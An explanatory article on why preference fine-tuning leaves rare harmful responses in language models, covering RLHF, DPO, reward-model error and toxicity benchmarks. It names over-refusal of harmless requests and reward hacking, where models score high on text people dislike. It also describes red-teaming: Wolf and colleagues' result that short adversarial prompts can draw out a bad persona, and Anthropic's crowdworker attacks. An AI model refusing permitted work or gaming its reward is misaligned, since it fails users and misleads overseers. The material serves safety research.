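# Preference fine-tuning and the rare harmful responses it leaves behind

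## What preference fine-tuning does to a language model

Preference fine-tuning is a stage in the training of chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The developer starts with a language model that has learned to continue text by training on a huge collection of web pages and other documents. This model will continue an insult or dangerous instructions as readily as a cake recipe. In preference fine-tuning, a person or another AI system picks the better of two responses to a prompt, and the training makes responses like the preferred one more likely. The best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

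Preference fine-tuning can make harmful responses much rarer, but it does not bring their probability to zero. The harmful responses a model can still give afterwards are its residual failures.

### A response is a random draw

A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Llama 2, a model family that Meta released in 2023, has a vocabulary of 32,000 of them. Given a prompt and whatever text already follows it, the model computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Software draws one token at random with those probabilities and adds it to the text, and the model then computes a fresh set of probabilities for the next position. The probability of a complete response $y$ to a prompt $x$ is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

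$$\pi(y\mid x)=\prod_t \pi(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t})$$

Here $y_t$ is the token at position $t$ and $y_{<t}$ are the tokens before it. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) also defines a language model as a conditional probability distribution over sequences of text.

The failure probability of a prompt $x$ is the sum of the probabilities of all the responses to it that would count as harmful. It is the chance that a single draw gives a harmful response. A prompt with a failure probability of 0.001 will almost always look safe to someone who tries it once, but if a thousand people each send it once, the chance that at least one of them receives a harmful response is about 63%.

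A setting called temperature affects how the software draws each token. At temperature 1, the draw follows the model's probabilities exactly, and at temperature 0, the software always takes the most probable token. Some systems also discard the least probable tokens before drawing. A test at temperature 0 yields one response per prompt, so it cannot reveal a harmful response that would appear once in a thousand sampled responses.

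### RLHF step by step

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the version of RLHF that much later work builds on. OpenAI used it to turn GPT-3, which only continued text, into InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. About 40 contractors first wrote good answers to prompts, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers. This step is ordinary supervised fine-tuning on some 13,000 prompts and uses no comparisons between answers. The preference stage starts from the resulting model.

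The contractors then ranked four to nine responses to each prompt from best to worst. A ranking of nine responses compares 36 pairs, so the roughly 33,000 prompts in this step produced many judgements that one response is better than another.

OpenAI used the pairs to fit a reward model, a separate network that takes a prompt and a response and returns one number. The Bradley-Terry formula, which statisticians also use to rank sports teams from their results against each other, ties these numbers to human choices:

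$$P(y_w \text{ beats } y_l\mid x)=\frac{e^{r(x,y_w)}}{e^{r(x,y_w)}+e^{r(x,y_l)}}=\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)$$

Here, $r$ is the reward model's score, $y_w$ is the response the person chose, $y_l$ is the one they rejected, and $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$. If the scores are equal, each response has a 50% chance of being chosen. A response that scores two points higher than the other has an 88% chance, and one that scores five points higher has a more than 99% chance. Fitting the reward model means adjusting it to make the contractors' actual choices as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising the average of $-\log\sigma(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l))$ over all the pairs.

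The formula uses only the difference between two scores. Adding ten points to every score changes nothing, so nothing in the formula determines what score counts as safe. OpenAI had to set a zero by convention, at the average score of the contractors' own answers. The underlying judgements are relative too. In *Llama 2*, Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) sorted Meta's safety comparisons by whether the responses were safe. Both responses were unsafe in 35% of the comparisons, both were safe in 47%, and one was safe and the other unsafe in only 18%.

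Reward models also make many mistakes. OpenAI's contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time, and reward models predicted the choices of contractors outside their training group with about 70% accuracy. Meta's safety reward model picked the annotator's preferred response 94% of the time when the annotator had marked it as significantly better, but only 55% of the time, little better than chance, when the annotator saw almost no difference.

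In the last step the reward model takes over from the people. The current model responds to prompts from the training set, the reward model scores the responses, and an algorithm called PPO (proximal policy optimization) shifts the language model towards whatever scored well. The quantity to maximise is the expected reward minus a KL penalty:

$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\;y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\left[r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

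The prompts $x$ come from the training set $D$ and the responses $y$ from the model in training. The logarithm compares a response's current probability with its probability under the starting model. Its average over the model's responses is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution has moved from another, and $\beta$ sets how heavily that movement is penalized. The penalty is needed because the reward model only approximates human preferences, and a language model trained to maximize the reward alone can produce text that scores high but that people dislike. Ouyang and colleagues found that human ratings were best with $\beta$ around 0.01 to 0.02 and poor with either no penalty or a very heavy one. The objective also has an exact solution, which reweights the starting model's probabilities according to reward.

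InstructGPT's main training run drew 256,000 responses to about 31,000 prompts. Meta's procedure for Llama 2 was larger, with over 1.4 million comparisons and repeated rounds of tuning. Before each round, annotators compared responses from the latest model, because a reward model becomes less accurate when the language model's responses drift away from those in the reward model's training data. Meta also trained two reward models, one for helpfulness and one for safety. Tuning used the safety score whenever the prompt was tagged as risky or the score fell below 0.15. At that threshold, the safety model caught 55% of the unsafe responses in Meta's test set, and 89% of the responses it flagged were unsafe.

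### DPO and feedback from AI systems

Fitting a reward model and then sampling against it takes a lot of machinery. Direct preference optimization, or DPO, which researchers at Stanford introduced in 2023, does without both. It trains the language model directly on stored comparisons by minimising

$$-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)$$

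This is the Bradley-Terry loss with the reward score replaced by a measure of how much more probable the response has become than it was in the starting model. Training widens the gap between the chosen response and the rejected one, and it can do so even while both become less probable, as long as the rejected one falls faster. Monteiro Paes and colleagues count DPO among the methods that share the same underlying aim of maximizing reward minus a KL penalty. In practice, basic DPO works from a fixed file of response pairs, whereas RLHF keeps drawing new responses from the model during training.

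Human comparisons are slow and expensive, so AI systems now do much of the labelling. A developer asks a language model which of two responses to a prompt better fits some written principles, then trains on the answer as if a person had given it. Anthropic popularised this in late 2022 under the name constitutional AI.

Meta generated part of Llama 2's safety data automatically. It put an instruction such as "You are a safe and responsible assistant" in front of risky prompts, collected the safer responses, and trained the model to give them without the instruction. For each prompt, Meta kept the new response only if the safety reward model scored it higher than the original. Automated labels make it easier to cover many more prompts, but any blind spot in the labelling model can carry over to the tuned one.

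### Judges and ToxiGen

To measure how often a model fails, researchers must decide which responses count as failures. Human raters can judge a few thousand responses. For more than that, researchers use a classifier or another language model as the judge. *Curiosity-Driven Red-Teaming for Large Language Models* (Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2024) uses a typical judge, a hate-speech classifier that estimates the probability that a response is toxic. The response counts as toxic if that probability exceeds a threshold, so lowering the threshold can raise the measured failure rate of the same model.

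The classifiers err in both directions. *ToxiGen* (Hartvigsen, Gabriel and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of "child abuse is wrong, racism is wrong, sexism is wrong", a harmless sentence that classifiers flag as hateful. Classifiers also fail to flag the claim that members of a group "have been bred to be good at sports and entertainment". These errors come from training data scraped from the web, where mentions of minority groups often occur in hateful text (in one dataset, over 93% of the mentions of Jewish people carried a toxic label), so a classifier can score well by reacting to the mention and ignoring the meaning.

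Hartvigsen and colleagues built the ToxiGen dataset to correct this. It holds 274,186 short statements about 13 minority groups, half of them toxic and half benign, and 98.2% contain no slur or swearword. To generate the statements, the researchers showed GPT-3 neutral or hateful sentences about a group, and it wrote similar ones. For about 14,000 of the statements, they also steered GPT-3, token by token, towards sentences that a classifier would misjudge. Human annotators labelled 94.5% of the toxic examples in a difficult subset as hate speech.

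ToxiGen was meant for training better classifiers, but it can also be used to test text generators. The tester prompts a model with a ToxiGen statement and checks whether the output is toxic. Meta tested Llama 2 this way, using a revised version of the dataset that left out prompts whose target group annotators had disagreed about. It judged the outputs with ToxiGen's own classifier, a version of the small language model RoBERTa further trained for this task. This classifier detects hateful language, so it would presumably not flag harmful text of other kinds, such as a polite and accurate guide to shoplifting.

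### How far toxicity fell

The early results for InstructGPT were modest. Ouyang and colleagues had the models complete 5,000 sentence openings from RealToxicityPrompts, deliberately including many toxic ones, and used Google's Perspective tool to score each completion's toxicity from 0 to 1. With no further instruction, GPT-3 averaged 0.231 and InstructGPT 0.234, so the training made no real difference. When instructed to be polite and respectful, GPT-3 scored 0.233 and InstructGPT 0.196. When instructed to be maximally biased and offensive, InstructGPT scored 0.400, well above GPT-3's 0.285.

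During training, OpenAI told its contractors to put helpfulness to the user first, even where a request might be harmful, so the resulting model followed instructions better, including harmful ones. The comparisons may have had very little effect on toxicity. The starting model, which had only supervised fine-tuning, scored 0.211 without an instruction and 0.199 with an instruction to be respectful. All of these tests ran at temperature 0, so they don't measure less likely completions.

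Meta trained directly for safety, and its results were very different. Touvron and colleagues report that toxic responses to ToxiGen prompts fell from 21.25% for the pretrained 7B model (7 billion parameters) to 0.00% for the chat version, and from 24.60% to 0.01% for the 70B model. The chat models had gone through supervised fine-tuning, RLHF and the training on safer responses described above, so the drop can't be attributed to RLHF alone. The paper also breaks the rates down by minority group, and those percentages imply a test of roughly 8,000 prompts, with one toxic response from the 70B model, two from the 34B model and none from the two smaller ones.

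That was in 2023, and both model families are now far behind current chatbots. Later tests of open models have mostly used other prompts and other judges, and their results are less clear-cut. *The effect of fine-tuning on language model toxicity* (2024) uses a mix of prompt sets and counts a response as toxic when its score is above 0.5. *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models* (2026) separates toxic prompts from non-toxic ones and reports a "toxicity probability" calculated over multiple outputs.

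| Model | Prompts | Before tuning | After tuning | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | ToxiGen | 21.25% | 0.00% | Touvron and colleagues |
| Llama 2 13B | ToxiGen | 26.10% | 0.00% | Touvron and colleagues |
| Llama 2 34B | ToxiGen | 21.19% | 0.02% | Touvron and colleagues |
| Llama 2 70B | ToxiGen | 24.60% | 0.01% | Touvron and colleagues |
| Llama 2 7B | Mixed | 9.2% | 6.3% | *The effect of fine-tuning on language model toxicity* |
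| Llama 3.1 8B | Mixed | 7.8% | 4.1% | *The effect of fine-tuning on language model toxicity* |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Non-toxic | 20.33% | 2.58% | *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models* |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Toxic | 98.75% | 62.79% | *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models* |

Every row shows a fall, but the size of the fall depends heavily on the prompts. The Llama 2 7B chat model scored zero on Meta's test but gave toxic responses to 6.3% of the mixed prompts, and its rate was higher than before tuning on three of the six prompt sets in that mixture. Even on ToxiGen prompts, results vary widely. *Cleansing the Artificial Mind* (2026) reports toxic ratios between 33.7% and 39.5% on them for four tuned models, all newer than Llama 2. Differences in the choice of prompts, the judge and the sampling method probably account for most of the gap, since each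 can change the measured rate considerably, so these results don't show that Llama 2 was safer.

### Two ways for a failure to be rare

A model's overall failure rate is an average over the prompts that people send. If $D(x)$ now stands for the share of traffic that consists of prompt $x$, and $p(x)$ is that prompt's failure probability, then

$$\text{failure rate}=\sum_x D(x)\,p(x)$$

Models with the same average rate of harmful responses can fail in very different ways. Suppose one model always responds harmfully to one prompt in a million and never to the rest, while another has a one-in-a-million chance of responding harmfully to any prompt. Both fail on average once per million responses. Repeating an ordinary prompt reveals nothing about the first model, so a tester has to find the unusual prompt, which then works every time and can be passed on to others. The second model has no such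 prompt, and its failures show up only in a very large number of samples. Real models presumably mix the two, with some prompts that nearly always produce harmful responses, many that almost never do, and a range in between.

Llama 2 gives some idea of how much the choice of prompts matters. Meta's staff and contractors spent months red teaming it, which means searching for prompts that make a model respond harmfully. Over several rounds of red teaming and retraining, the number of successful prompts per person per hour on the 7B model fell from 1.8 to 0.45. At that rate, a person still found a violation roughly every two hours, even though a model of that size scored zero on ToxiGen. Meta's definition of a violation was broader than toxicity and included criminal plans and unqualified medical advice. Human raters also found violations in about 4% of the 34B chat model's responses to about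 2,000 adversarial prompts. Hong and colleagues later used an automated search to draw toxic responses from a preference-tuned Llama 2.

Touvron and colleagues call safety "inherently a long-tail problem", meaning that the difficulty lies in a small number of very specific cases. In their experiments, more safety data made the rare harmful responses less common, but it also made the model refuse more harmless requests that looked dangerous, such as one for a recipe for "Christmas crack", a sweet. The refusal rate reached 27% on a set of 210 such borderline prompts.

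The acceptable rate of harmful responses depends on how many responses a model gives. At a rate of one per million, a service that gives a billion responses a day would produce about a thousand harmful ones daily. A benchmark of ordinary size is too small to reliably detect failures this rare. On 8,000 randomly chosen prompts, a model with that failure rate would get a perfect score more than 99% of the time. A model that failed once in 10,000 responses, or 100,000 times a day at the same volume, would still get a perfect score about 45% of the time.

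## Mathematical arguments for why some harmful responses survive

At the exact optimum of the RLHF objective, a harmful response can be extremely rare but never impossible. How rare it becomes depends mostly on the difference between the reward model's scores for harmful and safe responses.

### The optimum of the KL-penalised objective

For a single prompt $x$, define a new distribution by reweighting the starting model:

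$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\text{start}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

$Z(x)$ is the sum of the numerator over all possible responses, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

Putting this expression in place of the reward turns the whole objective into

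$$\beta\log Z(x)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

The first term does not depend on the model being trained. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the objective is highest when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$.

An exponential is always greater than zero, so any response the starting model could give keeps some probability at the optimum. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that a response with zero probability under the starting model also stays at zero. *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering* (2026) uses the term "support-preserving" for training that leaves the set of possible responses unchanged.

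Suppose the starting model responds harmfully to some prompt 5% of the time. Suppose the reward model gives all safe responses the same score and all harmful ones the same lower score. At the optimum, the odds of a harmful response are the original odds, 5 to 95, multiplied by $e^{-\Delta/\beta}$, where $\Delta$ is the gap between the two scores.

| Reward gap $\Delta$ | Probability of a harmful response at the optimum |
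|---|---|
| 0 | 5% |
| $1\beta$ | 1.9% |
| $4\beta$ | 0.1% |
| $8\beta$ | 1.8 in 100,000 |
| $16\beta$ | 6 in a billion |

If the true gap is $8\beta$ but the reward model's scores differ by only $1\beta$, perhaps because the harmful response is of an unfamiliar kind, the same training leaves that response about a thousand times as likely as it would be with accurate scores.

In practice $\beta$ can be very small. At 0.02, a value that worked well for InstructGPT, a gap of $8\beta$ is only 0.16 reward points. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, people would then prefer the safe response 54% of the time. A gap of two points, where they would prefer it 88% of the time, is $100\beta$. At the optimum, that gap would reduce the 5% to about 2 in $10^{45}$, which is too rare for anyone to ever see. So if training reached the optimum, nearly all the harmful responses people saw would be ones that the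 reward model scored about as high as the safe responses, or higher.

The KL penalty is a weak explanation for the harmful responses that remain, because it only slightly favors keeping them. In the $8\beta$ example, a model that never responded harmfully would fall short of the maximum by only $0.000018\beta$. Even without the penalty, the probability of a harmful response would not reach exactly zero. A language model computes its token probabilities with an exponential function, so every token has a probability above zero, and so does every response of finite length, including random gibberish. Probabilities of exactly zero come mainly from software that discards the least probable tokens before drawing one.

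Su, Kempe and Ullrich (2024), in *Mission Impossible*, do see the penalty as a problem. They argue that supervised fine-tuning leaves harmful responses in the starting model, and that the penalty then keeps the tuned model close to it. For a harmful prompt, they instead penalise departure from the starting model's responses to a safer version of the prompt, such as one with an added instruction to follow ethical standards. This replaces the starting model's distribution in the formula for $\pi^*$ with one where harmful responses are already less common. If the instruction cut the share of harmful responses from 5% to 0.5%, a reward gap of $1\beta$ would leave about 0.18% instead of 1.9%.

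A modified version of DPO was tested on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests. The starting model complied with 32.25% of the direct requests, ordinary DPO reduced that to 27.5%, and the modified version reduced it to 23.5%. These tests ran at temperature 0, so they provide little evidence about harmful responses that survive with small probability.

### The largest reward gain for a KL budget

Monteiro Paes and colleagues worked out how much reward the best possible training could gain for a given amount of movement away from the starting model. The proof is short. Average the rearranged formula for $r$ over the optimally tuned model's responses, average it again over the starting model's, and subtract. The $\log Z$ terms cancel, which leaves

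$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[r]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{start}}}[r]=\beta\,\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\|\pi_{\text{start}})+\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{start}}\|\pi^*)\big]$$

The sum in brackets is called the Jeffreys divergence. Earlier work gave only an upper bound, which was proportional to the square root of the KL divergence and required rewards without too many extreme values. The new formula is exact for any reward. Each value of $\beta$ gives one point on a curve of the largest possible gain against KL divergence. Before any training, a developer can estimate this curve from about a thousand of the starting model's responses per prompt.

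For a safety test, the researchers used Zephyr-7B, a chat model whose only fine-tuning was supervised, and a reward model fitted to safety comparisons. The largest possible gain over the range of KL divergence they studied was 2.76 reward points. Best-of-N sampling, which draws N responses and returns the one with the highest score, gained 2.72. After a search over training settings, the best PPO run gained 2.08, and the best run of GRPO, a related algorithm that scores each response relative to others for the same prompt, gained 2.12. The worst PPO run gained only 0.92. Training can evidently stop well short of the optimum, so the tiny probabilities in the formula are not predictions for models trained this way.

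Knowing that a model is close to the limit wouldn't help much in estimating its rare failures anyway. In the $8\beta$ example, the entire gain in average reward is about $0.4\beta$, since 5% of responses improve by $8\beta$. Removing the last 1.8 harmful responses in 100,000 would add only $0.00014\beta$. Two models with practically the same average reward could therefore have failure probabilities that differ a thousandfold.

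### Errors in the reward

Everything so far takes the reward as given. If the reward model's score is the true reward plus an error $e(x,y)$, then

$$\tilde\pi(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi^*(y\mid x)\,e^{\,e(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $\pi^*$ is now the model that a perfect reward would have produced and $\tilde\pi$ is the one that training aims for instead. Monteiro Paes and colleagues show that the loss in true reward depends on this exponential factor, and so on the size of the error relative to $\beta$.

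A lighter penalty therefore lets the same scoring mistake produce more harmful responses. Suppose the reward model wrongly scores the harmful responses one point above the safe ones. Their probability at the optimum rises from 5% to 12.5% with $\beta=1$, and to 99.9% with $\beta=0.1$. The average score from the reward model rises in both cases, so a developer who watched only that score would see an improvement.

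A reward model can fit its comparisons perfectly and still make large errors. Monteiro Paes and colleagues give the example of responses that fall into two groups, such as helpful answers and refusals, where annotators only compare responses within the same group. Adding 100 points to every helpful answer's score then leaves the fit unchanged, because the differences within each group stay the same. Such comparisons can't determine whether a refusal should score higher than a harmful answer. That requires mixed pairs, which made up just 18% of Meta's safety comparisons for Llama 2. Some mixed pairs are enough to link the groups for familiar requests, but for a kind of request with none, the reward model has to extrapolate the offset between the groups' scores.

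The same paper proves that averaging $n$ reward models shrinks the loss from reward error in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, provided the models' errors are independent and average out to zero. A mistake that all the models share, because they learned from the same annotators, would remain however many models the developer used.

Very large errors could do more damage. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that if extreme errors are rare enough, loosening the KL penalty still makes the optimal model better by the true standard. If extreme errors are more common ("heavy-tailed"), some models can reach an arbitrarily high reward while being no better than the starting model, because a small share of responses with enormous scores can raise the average a lot while adding little KL divergence. The reward models they measured did not appear to be heavy-tailed. *Tail-Aware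 Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) proposes a different penalty, based on the Rényi divergence, that limits the influence of extreme scores. Extreme errors are probably not central to residual failures, since the moderate errors in the examples above are enough to keep a harmful response common.

### Coverage, and why DPO needs more of it

RLHF and DPO aim at the same optimum, but they don't need the same conditions to get there. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, expressed the difference in terms of coverage. They assumed that the compared responses come from the starting model, and asked how well that model covers the responses a tuned model might give. Global coverage means that there is a constant $C$ such that

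$$\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y\mid x)}\le C$$

for every prompt that occurs, every response, and every model $\pi$ that training could produce. Partial coverage asks for the same bound only for models within a certain KL divergence of the starting model.

DPO needs global coverage because its loss depends only on the responses in its comparison data. Imagine a prompt with three possible responses, A, B and C. The starting model gives A and B half the time each and never gives C, so the data compare only A with B. Suppose one trained model gives A 90% of the time and B 10%, while another gives A 9%, B 1% and C 90%. Both have the same DPO loss, because the loss depends on the ratio of A to B, which is nine to one in each. If C is harmful, the loss doesn't penalize the second model for giving it. Song and colleagues prove the stronger result that DPO can still give C some probability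 even if the rewards it implies for A and B are almost exactly right.

RLHF trains on fresh samples, so C would appear in them as soon as it became likely. Its KL penalty would then be enormous, and training would make it less likely again. Song and colleagues prove that partial coverage is enough for RLHF if the reward model's scores stay between some limits $-R$ and $R$, because the trained model's KL divergence from the starting model is then at most $2R/\beta$. Without such limits, RLHF could fail in the same way if the reward model gave C an unlimited score. Developers commonly clip or rescale the scores.

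The guarantees are loose. With $R=5$ and $\beta=0.02$, the bound on the KL divergence is 500, which allows an enormous change in the model. Since real starting models give every response some probability, global coverage technically always holds, but with a $C$ so large that DPO's guarantee is useless. The mechanism matters more than the bounds. Fresh sampling can detect probability that has moved to responses outside the data, which is impossible with a fixed dataset, but the reward model still has to score those responses correctly. Both conditions also apply only to the distribution of prompts used in training, so neither method has any guarantee for kinds of prompts missing from the training set.

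To test the idea, Song and colleagues added a KL penalty on freshly drawn responses to DPO. On a summarisation task with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, the penalty reduced the KL divergence from 69 to 49. GPT-4 preferred the model's summary to a reference summary 50.5% of the time, up from 44% without the penalty. They did not measure harmful responses.

*Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) shows that DPO can lower the true reward even with global coverage and unlimited comparison data, depending on how often each pair of responses appears in the data. Song and colleagues had earlier proved that global coverage suffices, but they assumed that DPO had already fitted the rewards accurately on the data. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) studies versions of DPO that repeatedly generate and label new responses, and proves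 that they can be exponentially more efficient than any method limited to the starting model's responses.

### Losses that depend only on differences

DPO can also go wrong on the responses it trains on, because the gap between the preferred and rejected responses can widen while both probabilities rise or both fall. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, call the cause gradient entanglement.

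The gradient $g_w$ is the direction in which a small change to the model's weights raises the log-probability of the preferred response fastest, and $g_l$ is the same for the rejected response. After one small DPO step, the two log-probabilities change by approximately

$$\Delta\log\pi(y_w\mid x)\approx c\,\big(\|g_w\|^2-g_w\cdot g_l\big)$$

$$\Delta\log\pi(y_l\mid x)\approx c\,\big(g_w\cdot g_l-\|g_l\|^2\big)$$

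where $c$ is positive. The dot product $g_w\cdot g_l$ is large when the changes that favour one response also favour the other. Subtracting the second line from the first gives $c\,\|g_w-g_l\|^2$, which is never negative, so the step always widens the gap or leaves it alone. What happens to each response separately depends on the dot product, as some made-up numbers show.

| $\|g_w\|^2$ | $\|g_l\|^2$ | $g_w\cdot g_l$ | Preferred response | Rejected response |
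|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 1 | rises by $3c$ | falls by $3c$ |
| 1 | 4 | 1.5 | falls by $0.5c$ | falls by $2.5c$ |
| 4 | 1 | 1.5 | rises by $2.5c$ | rises by $0.5c$ |

In the last row, a rejected harmful response becomes more likely even though the loss has improved. Yuan and colleagues saw the probabilities of both the preferred and rejected responses rise in one training run on summaries. With DPO itself, both usually fell, because the rejected response tended to have the larger gradient. Some other methods add a term that keeps the preferred response likely. By the same algebra, this makes it harder for the rejected response to become less likely.

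Shared wording is one reason for a large dot product. Yuan and colleagues trained GPT-2 small, an old and tiny model, to label the sentiment of short messages. When the two responses were single words, "Positive" and "Negative", the correct one became more likely. When both words were followed by the same ending, such as "sentiment based on my judgement", the correct response became less likely, and it fell further with longer endings. A refusal and a harmful answer usually share far less text than this, so the effect may be weaker in safety data. But it could easily occur with two cautious refusals that are worded slightly differently.

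When both responses in a pair become less likely, the lost probability has to go to other responses. Song and colleagues construct an example where this helps, because the best response is missing from the data and DPO moves probability towards it. But the probability can also go to harmful responses. *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) reports that training Llama-3-8B-Instruct with DPO to refuse unsafe prompts lowered its refusal rate from 74.4% to 33.4%, because probability moved from the preferred refusals to harmful answers. The paper traces this to pairs of responses that the model represents internally in very similar ways, and filtering out those pairs largely prevented the problem.

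### Prompts that bring out a rare behaviour

A small failure probability on ordinary prompts may offer little protection against someone who chooses the prompt. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, tried to prove this with a framework they call Behavior Expectation Bounds. It gives every sentence a score from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good) for some behaviour, such as politeness, and rates a model by the expected score of the next sentence it produces. The framework treats the model's distribution over text as a mixture of two components:

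$$P=\alpha P_-+(1-\alpha)P_+$$

$P_-$ behaves badly, $P_+$ behaves well, and $\alpha$ is the weight of the bad component before any prompt. It is as if a coin toss chose one of two writers, who then produced the entire text. A prompt $s$ is evidence about which writer is at work, so by Bayes' rule the odds of the bad one become

$$\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\cdot\frac{P_-(s)}{P_+(s)}$$

These odds rise with each sentence that the bad writer would be much more likely to produce. Wolf and colleagues assume that each further sentence drawn from $P_-$ adds on average at least a fixed amount, here written $\kappa$, to the logarithm of $P_-(s)/P_+(s)$. The odds then grow by a factor of roughly $e^\kappa$ or more per sentence. If $\alpha$ is one in a billion and $\kappa=5$, three sentences bring the weight of the bad component to 0.3%, four to 33%, and five to 99%.

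Their main theorem turns this into a guarantee. If the bad component's expected score never exceeds some negative number $\gamma$, then there is a prompt of

$$\frac{1}{\kappa}\left(\log\frac1\alpha+\log\frac1\epsilon+\log 4\right)$$

sentences that brings the whole model's expected score below $\gamma+\epsilon$. In the example, with $\epsilon=0.1$, that is about five sentences. Making the bad component a thousand times rarer would lengthen the prompt by only about one and a half sentences. Sampling 100 responses and returning the best-behaved one would add less than one. A fixed safety instruction at the start of the conversation helps more, since the extra length needed grows in proportion to the instruction.

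The theorem assumes that the model's distribution contains a bad component that stays bad after every possible prompt and remains distinguishable from the good component however long the text gets. Any distribution can be split in two, but the two parts don't always meet these conditions. The result is often summarised without them, as the claim that some prompt can make any behaviour with non-zero probability likely. A model that has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a harmful sentence at every point, whatever came before, is a counterexample to that claim. Its harmful behaviour has non-zero probability, but no prompt makes it more likely. The theorem doesn't apply to this model because each additional harmful sentence in a row is another million times less likely, so no persistently bad component can keep a fixed weight $\alpha$.

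Real chatbots are clearly not like that, since context strongly affects what they write, and prompts that ask for a malicious persona did work on early versions of ChatGPT. It is harder to tell whether they are close enough to a two-part mixture. Wolf and colleagues could not extract the components from a real model, so they fine-tuned a copy of Llama 2 13B chat to behave badly and used it as a stand-in for $P_-$. For two behaviours, disagreeableness and hostility to immigration, they estimated $\kappa$ at 5 to 20 and $\alpha$ at between one in 66 million and one in 10 trillion. Prompts sampled from the bad copy made the ordinary chat model behave badly within a few sentences, roughly as the theory predicts. This is decent evidence for the mechanism in one 2023 model and for fairly mild behaviours, but it doesn't establish that dangerous instructions, for instance, form the same kind of component.

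Wolf and colleagues also found that $\kappa$ was about five times as large for the chat model as for the pretrained one. They conjecture that preference fine-tuning may therefore make bad behaviour rarer but easier to single out with a prompt. If it reduced $\alpha$ from one in a hundred to one in a billion but raised $\kappa$ from 1 to 5, the prompt needed to give the bad component even odds would shrink slightly, from 4.6 sentences to 4.1.

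An attacker faces practical obstacles that the theorem doesn't cover. The prompt in the proof is sampled from $P_-$, which outsiders can only approximate. A developer can also limit prompt length or screen prompts with a separate filter. *Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering* extends this kind of analysis to filters with limited computing power.

None of these results gives a failure rate for an actual model. Wolf and colleagues' theorem concerns prompts with a high failure probability, but people may almost never send those prompts. The formula for the optimum gives a positive failure probability wherever the starting model could fail. That probability could be 2% or 2 in $10^{45}$, depending on a reward gap that nobody knows for most prompts and on how close training came to the optimum.

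## Audits of the human-collected data used for safety training

A reward model's ability to separate harmful responses from safe ones depends on the human comparisons used to train it. Companies rarely publish those comparisons, so most of what outsiders know comes from a few open datasets. Anthropic released the best-known one in 2022, along with an unusually detailed account of how it recruited people to provoke harmful responses.

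### How people produce the comparisons

Anthropic hired 324 crowdworkers in the United States, nearly all through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022, *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*). Each worker chatted with an AI assistant and tried to "make the AI behave badly". At every turn the assistant offered two responses, and the worker picked the more harmful one. After about four turns, the worker rated the attack's success from 0 to 4. The instructions did not define harm.

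Every pick yields one comparison. Training then treats the other response as the preferred one, although the worker never said that it was acceptable.

The workers made 38,961 attacks, nearly half of them (17,739) on a single model with 52 billion parameters. This model had learned from 14 example conversations how a helpful and harmless assistant behaves, but had not gone through RLHF. Anthropic trained its reward model for harmlessness on the comparisons from these attacks. A kind of failure that appears only after RLHF would therefore be missing from those comparisons.

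The remaining attacks show how much RLHF helped. Anthropic randomly assigned workers to models of three sizes and four types: a plain language model, one given the example conversations, one that used rejection sampling, and one trained with RLHF. Rejection sampling, also called best-of-N sampling, showed the worker the best two of 16 responses. Models that used it were the hardest to attack at every size, though often because their responses were evasive. Only the RLHF models became harder to attack as they grew, judging by the reward model's score for the worst response in each conversation.

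The reward model's score is a questionable measure of RLHF, because RLHF trains a model to raise that score. The workers' ratings showed no clear trend with model size for any type of model. Even by the reward model's score, RLHF and rejection sampling improved the average but left a tail of very harmful responses.

The example conversations made no noticeable difference against human attackers, although they had seemed effective as a safety measure in Anthropic's earlier tests, which used fixed prompts from RealToxicityPrompts. Ganguli and colleagues suggest that the fixed prompts were less adversarial than human attackers, who could adapt to the assistant's replies.

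### Who the attackers were and what they tried

About 50 of the workers produced about 80% of the attacks. Of the 115 who answered a demographic survey, none was under 25, two were 65 or older and one identified as Hispanic. About two thirds had a college degree, compared with a third of the US population. Pay depended on completed conversations, which encouraged shortcuts. Some workers reused a template that asked for an insulting term starting with a given letter for some group, changing only the group and the letter.

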